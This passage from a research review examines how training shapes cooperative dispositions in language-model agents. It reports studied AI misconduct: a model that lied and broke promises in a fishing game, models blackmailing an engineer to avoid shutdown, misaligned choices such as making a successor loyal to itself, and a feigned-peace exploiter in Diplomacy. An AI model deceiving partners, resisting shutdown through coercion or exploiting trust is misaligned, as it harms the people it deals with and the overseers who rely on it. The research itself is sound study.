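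An evaluator who read only the explanations would have counted this as a success. The altruism vector had a milder version of the same problem. In the compensation game, the altruism ratings tripled between β = 0 and β = 5, while the amount paid rose by only half.

Sending a small sum to a known cheat may be sensible, but it isn't what the vector was supposed to produce. Forgiveness may be particularly hard to steer because it combines a preference with a belief. To trust a former cheat with $100, an agent has to be willing to overlook the past and has to expect better treatment this time.

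### Wanting to give and expecting to receive

To see whether a model represents its own generosity separately from other people's, Sun and Zhang built another vector from prompts that made Qwen optimistic or pessimistic about how altruistic others are. They then reversed the games and asked Qwen to predict how much the other player would give it. The expectation vector changed these predictions more than the altruism vector did, and more consistently in the intended direction. The two vectors only partly overlap.

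The distinction matters because greater trust can cancel out greater concern. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent cooperates only if w exceeds a cut-off, which rises with the agent's trust in its partner. Suppose w is 0.45 and the agent thinks its partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect. The cut-off is then 0.43, so the agent cooperates. Now suppose a developer raises w to 0.55 with a method that also makes the agent 90% sure that its partner will cooperate. The cut-off rises to 0.61, so the agent defects even though it cares more about its partner. If the method had raised only w, the cut-off would have stayed at 0.43 and the agent would still cooperate.

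Separate control would also help prevent exploitation, since a developer could make an agent generous without making it gullible. But Sun and Zhang compared the two vectors only on predictions, so the expectation vector may also change how much the model gives. A more optimistic prediction also doesn't show that the model's skill has changed. To measure a change in skill, researchers would have to compare the model's predictions with what real partners do, with and without steering.

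Saponara and colleagues found a similar separation in a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The model made self-interested choices when asked to divide points as a participant in an experiment, but gave prosocial answers when asked to predict how a participant would divide them. This gap appeared with the options in their usual order, and it may not be very stable because the order generally affected the results.

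### Supplying the preference in a prompt

The study's main experiment, described earlier, gave models one person's social value orientation before they played the take-or-pass Centipede game. Saponara and colleagues used 56 sets of choices made by human participants and weighted the models' answers by how common each set was. They compared how often models and people took the pot at each turn. The prompts reduced the average gap between models and people by 36% when the game ended in an even split and by 25% when it ended with nothing for either player.

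These gains required no training, but the models matched human behaviour poorly to begin with. In the version that ended with nothing, tossing a coin at every turn would still have matched human behaviour better than six of the eight models did. The prompt also stated the person's angle and category in words, so a model could have acted on the label without inferring anything from the six choices.

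The models' own measured orientations did not predict how they played by default. Saponara and colleagues conclude that the method does not need models to have stable social preferences of their own. It relies on their existing ability to work out which moves suit the preference given in the prompt.

### Documents that describe people

Training on documents can change how a model treats people, even if the documents don't tell it to be kind or unkind. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on synthetic news articles, research papers, forum threads and similar texts about people who use AI assistants. They made four sets of about 12,400 documents each, which covered the same tasks and settings but gave the users different motives. Most users wanted to help others in the prosocial set and to exploit others in the antisocial set. Two control sets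 described people pursuing legitimate goals of their own or just getting a task done.

The models then played a trust game in which they could send up to $10. The other player received three times whatever was sent and could return some of it. The original model sent $3.50 on average when it had no record of the other player's behaviour.

| Other player and record | Prosocial documents | Antisocial documents |
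|---|---|---|
| No record | $5.50 | $4.10 |
| Person, ten generous exchanges | $8.60 | $7.30 |
| AI-assistant user, ten generous exchanges | $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Person, ten exploitative exchanges | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device, ten exploitative exchanges | $5.40 | $7.20 |

The antisocial model distrusted people, especially the AI users its documents had described. It was not simply reluctant to part with money, because it sent most of its $10 to a random device with a bad record.

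The documents were about other people's motives, but they seem to have changed the model's preferences as well as its beliefs. When an AI-assistant user had a generous record, the two models predicted almost the same return on $10 ($14.90 and $15.20), yet the prosocial model sent more than twice as much. The experiment worked differently in OLMo 3.1, another open model, where the antisocial version predicted slightly more back from a stranger than the prosocial version did but sent only a third as much. Documents may therefore be a poor tool for changing generosity without also changing beliefs about others.

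The prosocial model was also easy to exploit. It sent nothing to a person with three exploitative exchanges on record but sent $4.30 to a person with ten. Kumar and colleagues do not explain why more evidence of cheating made it more generous.

### Kinder models that ran out of fish

Kumar and colleagues also had groups of five models share a lake holding 100 tons of fish. The remaining stock doubles each month, up to 100 tons, so the group can fish indefinitely if each member takes 10 tons a month. Groups of the original model lasted the full 12 months in all five runs. Groups of models trained on the prosocial documents lasted that long in only 6 of 15 runs, and groups of models trained on the antisocial documents lasted 1.1 months on average.

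The prosocial groups may have failed because their models had become less competent. Models trained on the documents sometimes wrote document-like text or gave answers that the simulation couldn't use. Brief training in tool use reduced these errors, including in the original model, but did not eliminate them. Putting one prosocial model in a group with four original models did little damage, and 14 of the 15 such groups lasted the year.

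A single antisocial model ruined every group it joined. Although nobody had trained it to lie in a game, in all 15 runs it privately planned in the first month to mislead the others, and it later broke 82% of its promises about how much it would catch. In one run it caught 25 tons, agreed to a limit of 15, and then privately decided to catch 25 again. When another player objected, it called its catch a miscalculation.

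The antisocial model had been told to maximise its long-term income, but this deception was a poor way to do it. The lake was empty after two months, leaving the model with 49 tons in total, when 10 tons a month for a year would have given it 120. In that run, the documents had made the model more willing to deceive without making it a good strategist.

The documents had other side effects. The antisocial model attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the others, but was also more likely to help with malicious ones. All four sets of documents lowered scores on tests of following instructions and avoiding common falsehoods, while school mathematics scores held steady. These losses occurred whatever motive the documents described, so they probably came from the training format rather than the disposition.

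### Training a model's character

Other researchers have trained models on descriptions of how an AI system should behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and acted well. The researchers then asked the models to choose between an aligned action and a tempting misaligned one, such as secretly making a successor loyal to themselves. The documents cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions drawn from sources that the documents did not cover.

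General ability was slightly lower in the models trained on the extra documents. After all the models were further trained as chat assistants, the one without the extra documents averaged 49% across seven benchmarks. A model trained on them throughout averaged 45%, and models trained on them only near the end averaged 47%. Tice and colleagues did only one run of each kind, so some of this difference may be chance.

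*Open Character Training* (2025) trained three small finished models to adopt a character described in a short constitution. Some of the training text was the models' own reflections on that character. The table gives benchmark scores for Qwen 2.5 7B, in percent, before this training and after training on each of three characters.

| Character | Avoiding falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Resolving pronouns (WinoGrande) | Science questions (ARC) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
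|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7 | 59.5 | 59.0 | 74.1 |
| Concerned with human flourishing | 47.9 | 70.2 | 61.3 | 74.2 |
| Loving | 47.4 | 70.0 | 60.5 | 74.4 |
| Deliberately misaligned | 35.6 | 67.2 | 52.7 | 73.5 |

*Open Character Training* concludes that only the misaligned character changed ability notably. But training the loving character also raised the score on WinoGrande by 10 points, far more than the sampling error. That benchmark tests whether a model can tell which person or thing a sentence refers to, which takes some common sense about people and objects. The loving character itself is unlikely to be the cause, because the misaligned character brought a gain of nearly 8 points, so something in the training procedure must have helped. In Llama 3.1 8B, the loving character lowered all five reported scores by between 0.5 and 2.2 points.

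Character training avoided some of the damage that steering does. A grader model judged the character-trained answers more coherent than the steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model.

Some training recipes make it hard to tell what caused a change in skill. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trains a model on documents about a constitution, then on answers that follow it, and then with rewards from a judge. The last two stages also include mathematics and programming problems, so a gain in general ability could come from those problems. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether changes in disposition last.

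These benchmarks, like Lu and colleagues' tests, don't measure strategic skill. They are good evidence only that training on documents doesn't produce a large general gain.

### Is the skill already there?

The case for low spillover from these methods therefore depends largely on how they work. A steering vector is the difference between two sets of the model's own answers, so it can pick out only a distinction the model already makes. It also adds the same numbers whoever the partner is, so it cannot by itself contain a prediction about that partner. A list of six choices about dividing points contains no advice on when to take a growing pot. The model must have learned that in pretraining, when it learned to predict large amounts of text, much of it about people with different motives.

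Work at Anthropic supports this explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which an AI agent reads that the man about to shut it down is having an affair. The researchers suspected that models blackmailed him because they treated the situation as a dramatic story and behaved as fictional AI systems often do. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

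Training on conversations in which the model advised users about the users' own ethical dilemmas produced an even larger improvement. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice reduced misconduct on three related tests as much as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. The effect of so little text is easier to explain if the model already understood the ethics and only needed to apply it to its own conduct.

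This training changed how the model used its understanding of other people, but the model could still identify ways to coerce them. In one published example, it lists blackmail as its first option, notes that the emails could destroy the man's marriage, and rejects the idea as manipulative.

If this account is right, spillover is low only when earlier training has already taught the skill. McKee and colleagues trained their coin-collecting agents from scratch. No prompt or steering vector could have made a selfish agent spare its partner's coins if it had never learned to tell the colours apart. Those agents needed further training, which taught them a skill along with the preference.

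A laboratory that starts with a capable language model may be able to shape its dispositions while adding almost no skill at exploiting people, as the strong form of the claim requires. But the finished agent can still exploit people about as well as the original model could, and only its disposition keeps it from doing so.

Two results suggest that these methods may not draw on much strategic understanding. GPT-5.4 Mini matched human play without reliably understanding the rules, and the forgiveness vector made Qwen talk like a forgiving person but not act like one. These models may have drawn mainly on knowledge of how kind people talk and what they usually choose. A disposition built on such knowledge would need little skill at predicting others, but it might fail when the kind choice is not obvious.

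A training method can also bring out skills that it did not teach. Qwen's gain on WinoGrande may be an example, since character training is unlikely to have taught it much about pronouns. The antisocial model's lies in the fishing game may be another, although its training documents did describe people deceiving each other. Tests for spillover should count both kinds of change, because it makes no difference to a victim whether training taught the model to deceive or made it readier to use an ability it already had.

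Training on documents can teach a model new things as well as bring out what it has already learned. Tice and colleagues note that their documents often describe an AI system considering a harmful action before deciding against it. A large model has probably already been trained on many such accounts, but a model with little knowledge of deception might learn something from them.

Researchers could test this argument by pretraining some small models on ordinary text and others on text with most discussion of people's beliefs and motives removed. They would then train all the models on the same documents about altruism and measure how much better each became at exploiting unfamiliar opponents. If the filtered models gained much more skill than the ordinary ones, that would be strong evidence that spillover is low in ordinary models because those models already have the skill. If neither kind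 gained much, and the documents still made both more generous, a model could learn altruism without much understanding of others.

The experiment would take a lot of computing, since training each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. It would also need a third set of models trained with an equal amount of other text removed. Most fiction, news and conversation includes discussion of beliefs and motives, and a model trained without it might be worse at almost everything.

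## How well must a cooperative agent understand others?

An agent that learned to care about others without learning to understand them would be easy to exploit. Suppose it always cooperates in ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against a partner who always defects, it scores 0 and the partner scores 50. An agent that values its partner's points as much as its own would accept this result, because their combined score is higher than the 20 points they would get if both always defected. But the person it was playing for would object, because they would get 0 points instead of 10.

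The central difficulty for the strategy is that good will has to last among partners who would take advantage of it, and protecting it may require the very skill at modelling others that the strategy tries not to teach. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants the dispositions it funds to produce mutually beneficial outcomes even among "exploiter agents", reasoning that hardly anyone would deploy an agent that always cooperates in Prisoner's Dilemmas. *Cooperative Agents*, another unit of the foundation's introductory course, asks students which assistant they would choose for themselves. It suggests that most people and companies would prefer one that negotiates good deals for them to one that always puts the common good first.

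How serious the difficulty is depends on how much understanding the protection takes. In the simplest case, it takes almost none.

### Remembering one move

Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. Over ten rounds, it scores 9 points against a constant defector, which scores 14, while two tit-for-tat players score 30 each. The player has to remember only one move and needs no idea of what its partner wants or believes.

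Tit-for-tat became famous in the 1980s, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for two tournaments. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran the surviving code from the second tournament, in which 63 programs played each other for these same payoffs. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the 25,000 reruns, even though its code for choosing a move is one line long. The mix of programs favored it, since the average program cooperated 75% of the time.

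Other work also suggests that simple rules can produce a lot of cooperation. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), adding tit-for-tat to a simulated population of unconditional cooperators and defectors raised cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and two related games, at least when watching the partner cost nothing. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* points out that much evolutionary theory of cooperation doesn't specify whether individuals understand the game they play. In many of the theory's models, individuals just copy whoever is doing well.

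### Mistakes and hidden moves

Tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other copies the defection in the next round, the first then copies it back, and they keep taking turns to defect. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second mistake may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. Over a long enough game, they spend a quarter of the rounds in each of the four combinations of moves and average 2.25 points a round, however rare the mistakes are.

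One remedy is to forgive some defections. Generous tit-for-tat forgives each defection with a one-in-three chance, so a mistake leads to only two further defections on average. If it forgave more often, a partner could gain by defecting occasionally. At the one-in-three rate, a partner who defects once and then returns to cooperating gains 2 points immediately and has a two-in-three chance of losing 3 in the next round, so on average it gains nothing.

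| Strategy | Ten rounds against a constant defector | Points per round in a long game against a copy, with 1% mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 (defector gets 50) | 2.99 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 (defector gets 14) | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 6 (defector gets 26) | 2.97 |
| Always defect | 10 (defector gets 10) | 1.03 |

Generous tit-for-tat loses more to the defector because it responds to deliberate defection the same way it responds to a mistake. A program by Otto Borufsen, one of Axelrod's original entrants, is designed to distinguish the two. It plays much like tit-for-tat but can break cycles of retaliation, and every 25 moves it checks how often its partner has cooperated. If the partner seems to be playing randomly or mostly defecting, it starts defecting. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of all moves at random, Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat,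 and cooperation across the tournament fell from 75% to 65%.

Counting a partner's defections takes much less than understanding its mind, but an agent that sorts its partners can also notice which ones never retaliate. Knight and colleagues ran a larger tournament of 272 programs, including some produced by machine learning. The top programs seemed to succeed partly by exploiting weaker ones. The overall winner chooses its moves from a 64-entry table, using only its partner's first two moves and both players' last two. So exploitation is also possible without a theory of mind, at least against fixed programs in a game this simple.

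Hidden moves are a bigger problem because they leave tit-for-tat with nothing to copy. Theorists have shown that two selfish players can still sustain cooperation when each sees only an unreliable private signal of the other's moves, but *Repeated Multimarket Contact with Private Monitoring* (2016) calls the required strategies "excessively complicated".

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, found a simpler method. In one of their games, two agents live on opposite sides of a lake. Young fish are worth 1 point, but if left alone they swim to the other side and mature, and are then worth 3. Each agent should leave the young fish for the other, but neither can see whether the other does. Their agent watches only its own catch. It works out in advance how much it would earn with a cooperative partner and with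 a selfish one, sets a threshold between the two, and cooperates as long as its earnings stay above the threshold. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in the long run two cooperators get the full benefit of cooperation, and that a partner who keeps the agent's earnings below the threshold does no better than under mutual defection.

An agent that watches only its own results has no model of its partner, so it is slow to distinguish bad luck from bad treatment. In one version of the video game Pong, a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. In a riskier version, the opponent instead has a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 points, which is the same average loss. If a partner scores five times in this version, there is a 59% chance that the agent loses no points. In short games of the riskier version, defectors exploited agents that watched only their results, but not agents that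 judged each action by its expected effect.

The method also has a drawback unrelated to understanding others. To threaten a selfish partner with selfish behaviour, an agent must be good at behaving selfishly. This takes no skill in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the fishing game the agent has to learn it, so Peysakhovich and Lerer trained one set of behaviour with a prosocial reward and another with a selfish one. Anyone who stole the finished agent would therefore get a competent defector as well as a cooperator.

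In large groups, watching one's partner or one's own results may not help. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) considers games in which players receive signals that barely depend on any one player's actions, as often happens when there are many players. It proves that in any equilibrium, players act in every round roughly as they would in a one-round game. For selfish players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, this means defecting, however well they model each other. Concern for others can still produce cooperation here, though strategic skill can't, because an agent that cares enough about the group will contribute even if nobody would notice.

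### Five degrees of understanding

How much an agent needs to know about others therefore depends on its surroundings. The table lists five degrees of this knowledge, from none to the most demanding, and what each offers a cooperator and an exploiter.

| What the agent works out | Example | Use to a cooperator | Use to an exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the partner | Always cooperate | Never starts a feud | None |
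| What the partner did | Tit-for-tat | Limits losses to defectors | Carrying out simple threats |
| What type of partner it is | Borufsen's program | Stops cooperating with hostile partners | Finding partners who never retaliate |
| What the partner wants and believes | The Bayesian Reciprocator, described below | Tells fair retaliation from selfishness | Choosing lies and threats to suit the victim |
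| How its own acts will change the partner | Opponent shaping | Teaching the partner to cooperate | Teaching the partner to give in |

Opponent shaping means choosing moves for their effect on what a partner learns. *Cooperative Agents* explains it with two friends who each choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. Both want above all to go together, but the first prefers Bach and the second prefers Stravinsky. If the first friend learns by trial and error and the second always chooses Stravinsky, the first never gets any reward for choosing Bach and learns to choose Stravinsky every time. The Cooperative AI Foundation sees opponent shaping as a possible way to get other people's agents to cooperate without controlling how they work, although in this example one player uses it to get its own way.

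The case for shaping dispositions would be strong if cooperation required only the first two or three degrees of understanding, since tit-for-tat adds no skill that would help an agent exploit others. The last two degrees are the skills that this approach aims not to improve.

### Judging why a partner refused

Tit-for-tat relies on someone having labelled one move as cooperative. Most real choices come without labels and never recur in quite the same form. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent for such cases, the Bayesian Reciprocator. Its utility with one partner is

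U = own payoff + b × partner's payoff

where b is the probability, as far as the agent can tell, that the partner has this same utility function. It resembles the earlier weighted sum, except that the weight on the partner is now a belief, which the agent revises after every move. This undermines the idea of a planner and a utility function that a developer can change separately. The agent's concern for its partner depends on its skill at modelling that partner, and without the skill b would stay at its starting value of 0.5 forever.

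Suppose the agent can give up 1 point to give its partner 3, which it should do if b is above 1/3. For simplicity, suppose also that it considers only two kinds of partner, reciprocators and selfish players, and that 5% of moves are mistakes. If the partner refuses to give at its first opportunity, b falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the agent stops giving. If the partner gives first and refuses later, b rises to 0.95 and then falls back to 0.5, so the agent keeps giving. The agent forgives the later refusal because it already has some evidence of good will.

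A refusal is harder to interpret if the agent refused earlier. The partner may be selfish, may have made a mistake or may be retaliating fairly. To compare these explanations, the agent has to consider what the partner believes about the agent. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that without this recursive reasoning, agents can't distinguish a justified refusal from a selfish one. In principle the reasoning never ends, since Alice can wonder what Bob thinks Alice thinks, and so on. Their agent avoids this by assuming that everyone who saw the same events drew the same conclusions.

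One set of simulations placed Bayesian Reciprocators in populations of ten, in which more successful types spread. When every choice had different payoffs, Bayesian Reciprocators became the most common type once each pair interacted at least three times. With nine interactions, they beat selfish agents as long as fewer than 30% of moves were mistakes. In the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the simple cooperative strategies collapsed when more than 10% of moves were mistakes, while the Bayesian Reciprocator survived two to three times that rate. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes other simulations in which uncertainty about the game similarly allowed agents with a theory of mind to dominate the alternatives.

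These results are good evidence that understanding others helps in confusing surroundings, but weaker evidence that cooperation requires it, because simple strategies did well when mistakes were rare and games were long. We also can't tell from them how much training the skill would take, since Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built the inference into the agent and gave it a list of possible types that included the right ones. Even this agent had trouble when players saw different things. In a version where strangers judged each other by watching, selfish agents won once players misperceived 7.5% or more of the moves.

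The formula also leads the agent to exploit unconditional altruists. An altruist is not a reciprocator, so once the agent is sure it has met one, b falls to 0 and the agent accepts whatever the altruist gives without giving anything back. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their agent a "parochial cooperator" because it values only partners of its own type. A developer could remove the motive to exploit altruists by defining b as the probability that the partner isn't selfish. But the agent could still identify altruists, and a thief could change the formula back.

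A cooperative agent may not need many layers of reasoning about what others believe. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, cite broad experimental evidence that people use only a few. Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of a theory of mind*, simulated evolution in the take-or-pass game described earlier and found that strategies with limited reasoning flourished, provided that they sometimes made reasoning mistakes. However, a few layers may also be enough to deceive most people.

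### Peaceful players in a war game

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could cooperate without leaving themselves open to attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites the experiment as an example of how to study exploitability. In the board game Diplomacy, seven European powers fight over supply centres until one wins. The modified version has no single winner, and each winter a player earns one point for every centre it holds beyond its number of military units. Everyone can therefore do well by disarming, but disarming makes a player a tempting target for its neighbours.

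Most of the models disarmed when they played copies of themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-4 achieved the highest welfare. Mukobi and colleagues also put an exploiter in one of the seven seats. It played like GPT-4 until the other players had ten or fewer units left or three years had passed. Then it switched to a program that other researchers had trained to play ordinary Diplomacy and started conquering. Once it held more than ten centres, or only two years remained, it went back to playing like GPT-4 and disarmed to collect its points.

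A single exploiter profited at the others' expense. The victims, which Mukobi and colleagues describe as "extremely dovish and credulous", kept disarming while their neighbours behaved aggressively, and went on attributing peaceful motives to the exploiter long after it had turned belligerent.

A dovish player is unwilling to fight back, which is a matter of disposition, while a credulous one lacks the skill to recognise an attack. The models also left threatened positions undefended and didn't organise a joint response. A developer could make them more willing to retaliate without teaching them anything, but they would need more skill to know when and how to do it.

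The theoretical part of the study suggests that competence of this kind lets a group cooperate more. In a simplified game with at least six players, Mukobi and colleagues prove that a plan for everyone to disarm in the same year is stable for almost any year, if the others punish anyone who breaks it. Disarming earlier earns everyone more points but leaves time for a cheat to rearm and attack, so the other players have to be able to coordinate a punishment.

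Exploitation also took skill. The researchers first prompted language models to exploit the others, but this worked much less well than the specially trained program. Models have improved greatly since 2023 and are probably better now at both exploiting others and resisting exploitation. The study also measured exploitability in only one game for each choice of exploiters, so it is better evidence that peaceful models can be gullible than of how much they lose as a result.

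### Knowing a norm and keeping it

An agent that followed shared norms might not need to judge each partner separately. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a norm as a description of how each player should behave, a rule for deciding whether someone has deviated, and a punishment for deviating. An agent that wants to comply can still get any of these parts wrong. It may not know what the norm requires, or it may punish a partner who did nothing wrong.

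An agent can also know a norm and still not follow it. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on social dilemmas framed as business decisions, such as whether to train a product on data that violates users' privacy. The prompts made the ethical stakes explicit, so the models did not have to discover the norm. Alibaba's Qwen-3-235B-A22B chose the ethical option 7.9% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose it 76.3% of the time. In one published example, GPT-4o identifies an option as privacy-violating and chooses it anyway for the profit.

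All nine models were shown the norm, so most of the variation probably comes from how willing they were to follow it. This is encouraging for work on dispositions, which could raise compliance without teaching a model anything new about norms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compliance was the most conditional. The model matched its opponent's previous move about 76% of the time. Half the opponents always cooperated and half always defected, so a model that ignored them would have matched 50% of the time.

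Backmann and colleagues also report that the more ethical models earned less, but this follows from how they measured earnings. They compared each choice with the best possible reply to the opponent's move in that round, which in these games is always to defect, so a model that cooperates 76% of the time can score only about 24%. The measure leaves out any later gain from a partner cooperating in return, so it can't show that ethical agents do badly in the long run.

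Outside such experiments, an agent often has to infer a norm from how people behave and what they punish. This also involves modelling others, but it means learning what a group expects rather than one person's weaknesses. It is probably less useful for exploitation than reading an individual is, although a swindler also needs to know what people consider normal.

### Two ideas of fairness

Willingness to compromise can fail even when both sides are fair-minded. Stastny and colleagues illustrate this with an unequal version of the concert game, shown here with the first player's points listed first.

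| | Second chooses Bach | Second chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Going to hear Bach gives the highest total, 5 points instead of 4. Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player, who gets 2 points instead of 1. Tossing a coin each time gives averages of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product of the two scores, another well-known standard of fairness. An agent that values both players' points equally will choose Bach, whichever player it is, while one that cares most about equality will choose Stravinsky. If one company trains the first kind of agent and another trains the second, without consulting each other, the agents will go to different concerts and both score 0.

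Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them up. The agents cooperated well in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the coin-collecting game, which have only one obvious way to cooperate. In bargaining games like the one above, they did slightly worse when they shared a standard of fairness and much worse when their standards differed. In one game, agents mistook some of a partner's fair behaviour for cheating and punished it.

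More advanced modelling didn't solve the problem. Agents trained together with LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), a form of opponent shaping, agreed on a concert. But different pairs settled on different concerts, so agents from different pairs often failed to agree.

Stastny and colleagues found that it helped to give agents a list of acceptable standards instead of just one. If such an agent sees that its partner is merely following a different standard, it picks again from its own list, and it punishes only real defection. Agreement failed only when the two agents' lists had nothing in common. The list is a disposition, but using it this way takes skill, because the agent must recognise which standard its partner follows. The experiments made that easier than usual, since each agent knew its partner's exact rewards.

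A partner with a shorter list can take advantage of a flexible player. The next table shows the average points for flexible and stubborn players in the concert game, assuming that flexible players pick at random and leaving out the rounds lost before players agree.

| | Second is flexible | Second insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **First insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

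This has the structure of Chicken. Each player does best by insisting if the other gives way, but they get nothing if both insist. Stastny and colleagues conclude that agents face a fundamental trade-off between cooperating with a wide range of partners and being hard to exploit.

The losses are much smaller than those of an unconditional cooperator, though. Against a stubborn partner, the flexible first player gets 2 points instead of 4, and the flexible second player gets 1 instead of 2, so neither ends up with nothing. The developer can also leave unreasonable standards off the list. If the first and second players could get either 15 and 10 points or 1 and 11, no standard that treats them alike would favour the second outcome, so a flexible agent need not accept it, however stubborn its partner is. The developer can provide this protection without training the agent to read opponents.

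Real negotiators rarely know each other's payoffs. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) lists private information, combined with incentives to misrepresent it, among the main reasons rational agents go to war. Clifton describes two countries disputing a territory they cannot divide. If they agree on each side's chances of winning a war, they can hold a lottery with the same odds and avoid the losses of fighting.

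Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each country and a war would cost each of them 10. The first country believes it would win 60% of the time and proposes a lottery with those odds. The second also believes it would win 60% of the time. It expects 50 from a war and only 40 from the lottery, so if it is selfish it will fight. If it puts a weight w on the first country's payoff, it prefers the lottery when 40 + 60w is more than 50 + 30w, that is, when w is above 1/3. Concern for the other side can therefore prevent a war that a disagreement about the facts would otherwise cause.

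But the first country could also claim a 90% chance of winning. If the second country's w is above 2/3, it will accept those odds too, even though it still believes it would probably win. A considerate negotiator needs some way to tell an honest claim from a bluff, or its partners will learn to exaggerate.

### Using what a model already knows

Developers who start from a capable language model may not have to teach it much of this, because it will have learned a good deal about people in pretraining. *The Memory Curse* (2026) examines the written reasoning of models that cooperate consistently in repeated games, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. These models appear to combine a strong initial tendency to cooperate with an explicit understanding of why cooperating benefits them. After an early defection, they often still cooperate as a signal to repair trust. Nobody built them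 specially for cooperation, so they probably learned from ordinary training how a partner might interpret a friendly move.

That understanding does not reliably lead to cooperation. The same Llama model rarely cooperated in the games Affonso studied, and Backmann and colleagues found its behaviour hard to predict. A developer might have to train a model to use its understanding more consistently, especially against partners who try to cheat it. Spillover is most likely during this training, even for a model that already knows a lot, because practice at spotting cheats may also make it better at cheating. *Recursive Mind Reading Is Adapted to Reputation Management* (2025) finds that people seem to use the same layered reasoning to judge how cooperative others are and to appear cooperative themselves.

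Researchers could measure this by training two groups of models with the same prosocial reward. One group would play with honest partners whose moves are always visible, and the other would face exploiters, mistakes and hidden moves. Both groups would then take the goal-swapping test described earlier. If the second group earned much more than the first with a selfish goal, making good will robust would also make a stolen model more dangerous. If the two groups earned about the same, and the second had been harder to exploit before the swap, developers could protect a cooperative agent without making it much better at exploiting others.

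## Do trained dispositions survive later training and longer interaction?

After shaping a model's dispositions, developers usually go on to train it in mathematics, programming and following instructions. Customers then use it alongside other agents for long periods. Instilling a cooperative disposition without teaching the model anything dangerous achieves little if the disposition fades during this later training or use.

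### Longer memories, less cooperation

An agent can become less cooperative without further training. *The Memory Curse* had copies of seven language models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds they could see. The models knew that another round would almost certainly follow, so they had a reason to keep their partners cooperating. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, the models cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92% of its moves when it could see two past rounds, but in only 21% when it could see 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more.

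A defection drops out of the record after two rounds in one case and after 80 in the other. If the partner retaliates, that stays on the record too, and each new defection makes the record look worse. Tit-for-tat players can also get stuck retaliating against each other after one mistake, but they respond only to the last move, whereas these models seem to respond to the whole record.

To test whether the content of the history, rather than its length, had reduced cooperation, the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in a trust game with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models. This is not a safe remedy, though, because an agent with a falsified history can't recognise a partner who cheats. Simply showing an agent fewer rounds also puts it at a disadvantage. When a copy of Llama 4 Scout that saw two rounds played one that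 saw 80, the copy that saw two cooperated 28 percentage points more often.

### What post-training adds

A pretrained "base" model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example answers, and then usually train it further on people's preferences or some other reward. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared all three stages in seven families of small open models. Copies of each model played seven social dilemmas for 200 rounds and could see either the last two rounds or the last 40.

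The table gives the change in cooperation, in percentage points, when the visible history grew from 2 rounds to 40. The figures are averages across the six games in which players had two options.

| Model family | Base | After example answers | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| InternLM2 | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
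| Nemotron-Cascade | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Mistral / Zephyr | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| **Average** | **−1.2** | **−8.1** | **−10.9** |

In six of the seven model families, the models from both later training stages lost more cooperation than the base model did. Most of the damage occurred during training on example answers, before reward training began.

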